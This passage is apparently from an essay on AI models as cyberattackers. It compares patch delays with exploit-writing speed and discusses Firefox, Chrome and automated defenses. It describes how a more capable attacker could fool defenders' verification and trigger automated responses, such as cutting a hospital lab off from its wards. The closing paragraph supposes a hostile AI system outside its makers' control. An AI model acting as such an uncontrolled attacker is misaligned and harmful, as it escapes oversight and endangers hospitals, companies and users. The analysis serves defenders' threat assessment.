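Companies patch slowly enough that moderately capable systems already have time to attack. If a company takes 43 days to install a patch and GLM 5.3 takes two days to write an exploit, the attacker has 41 days to use it. A superintelligent system that wrote the exploit instantly would gain only two more days. It would gain even less against equipment that nobody can patch and accounts protected only by a password.

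An attacker's speed would matter more if Mozilla could deliver every fix within six hours of publishing it, because GLM 5.3 needed at least 12 hours to develop an attack. Skill would matter more against a better-protected target such as Chrome, which GLM 5.3 could not break into even with one hundred times the usual spending. A more skilled attacker might succeed there where a weaker one could not by buying more attempts. This would be a difference in kind only if even larger budgets also failed, which the experiment did not test.

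A more intelligent attacker could also make it harder for defenders to verify flaws and automate defenses. On a cloud platform with thousands of services, a superintelligent attacker might understand an interaction between services that defenders couldn't reproduce, so they might dismiss a warning about it as a false alarm. The attacker might also predict how an automatic defense would react. The National Academies' experts warn that attackers could exploit automated decisions. For example, an attacker might imitate an intrusion in a hospital's laboratory so that the security software disconnects the laboratory from the wards. A moderately capable system could try the same trick, but a better planner would probably need fewer attempts and give the staff less warning.

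Who gets to use the strongest system first depends mostly on who controls it. Anthropic could offer Mythos Preview to Microsoft and Apple because it controlled the model. If the strongest system were hostile and outside its makers' control, defenders would have to search for vulnerabilities with weaker models. Even if Mozilla ran those models on Firefox until they found nothing more, the hostile system might still find a way in.
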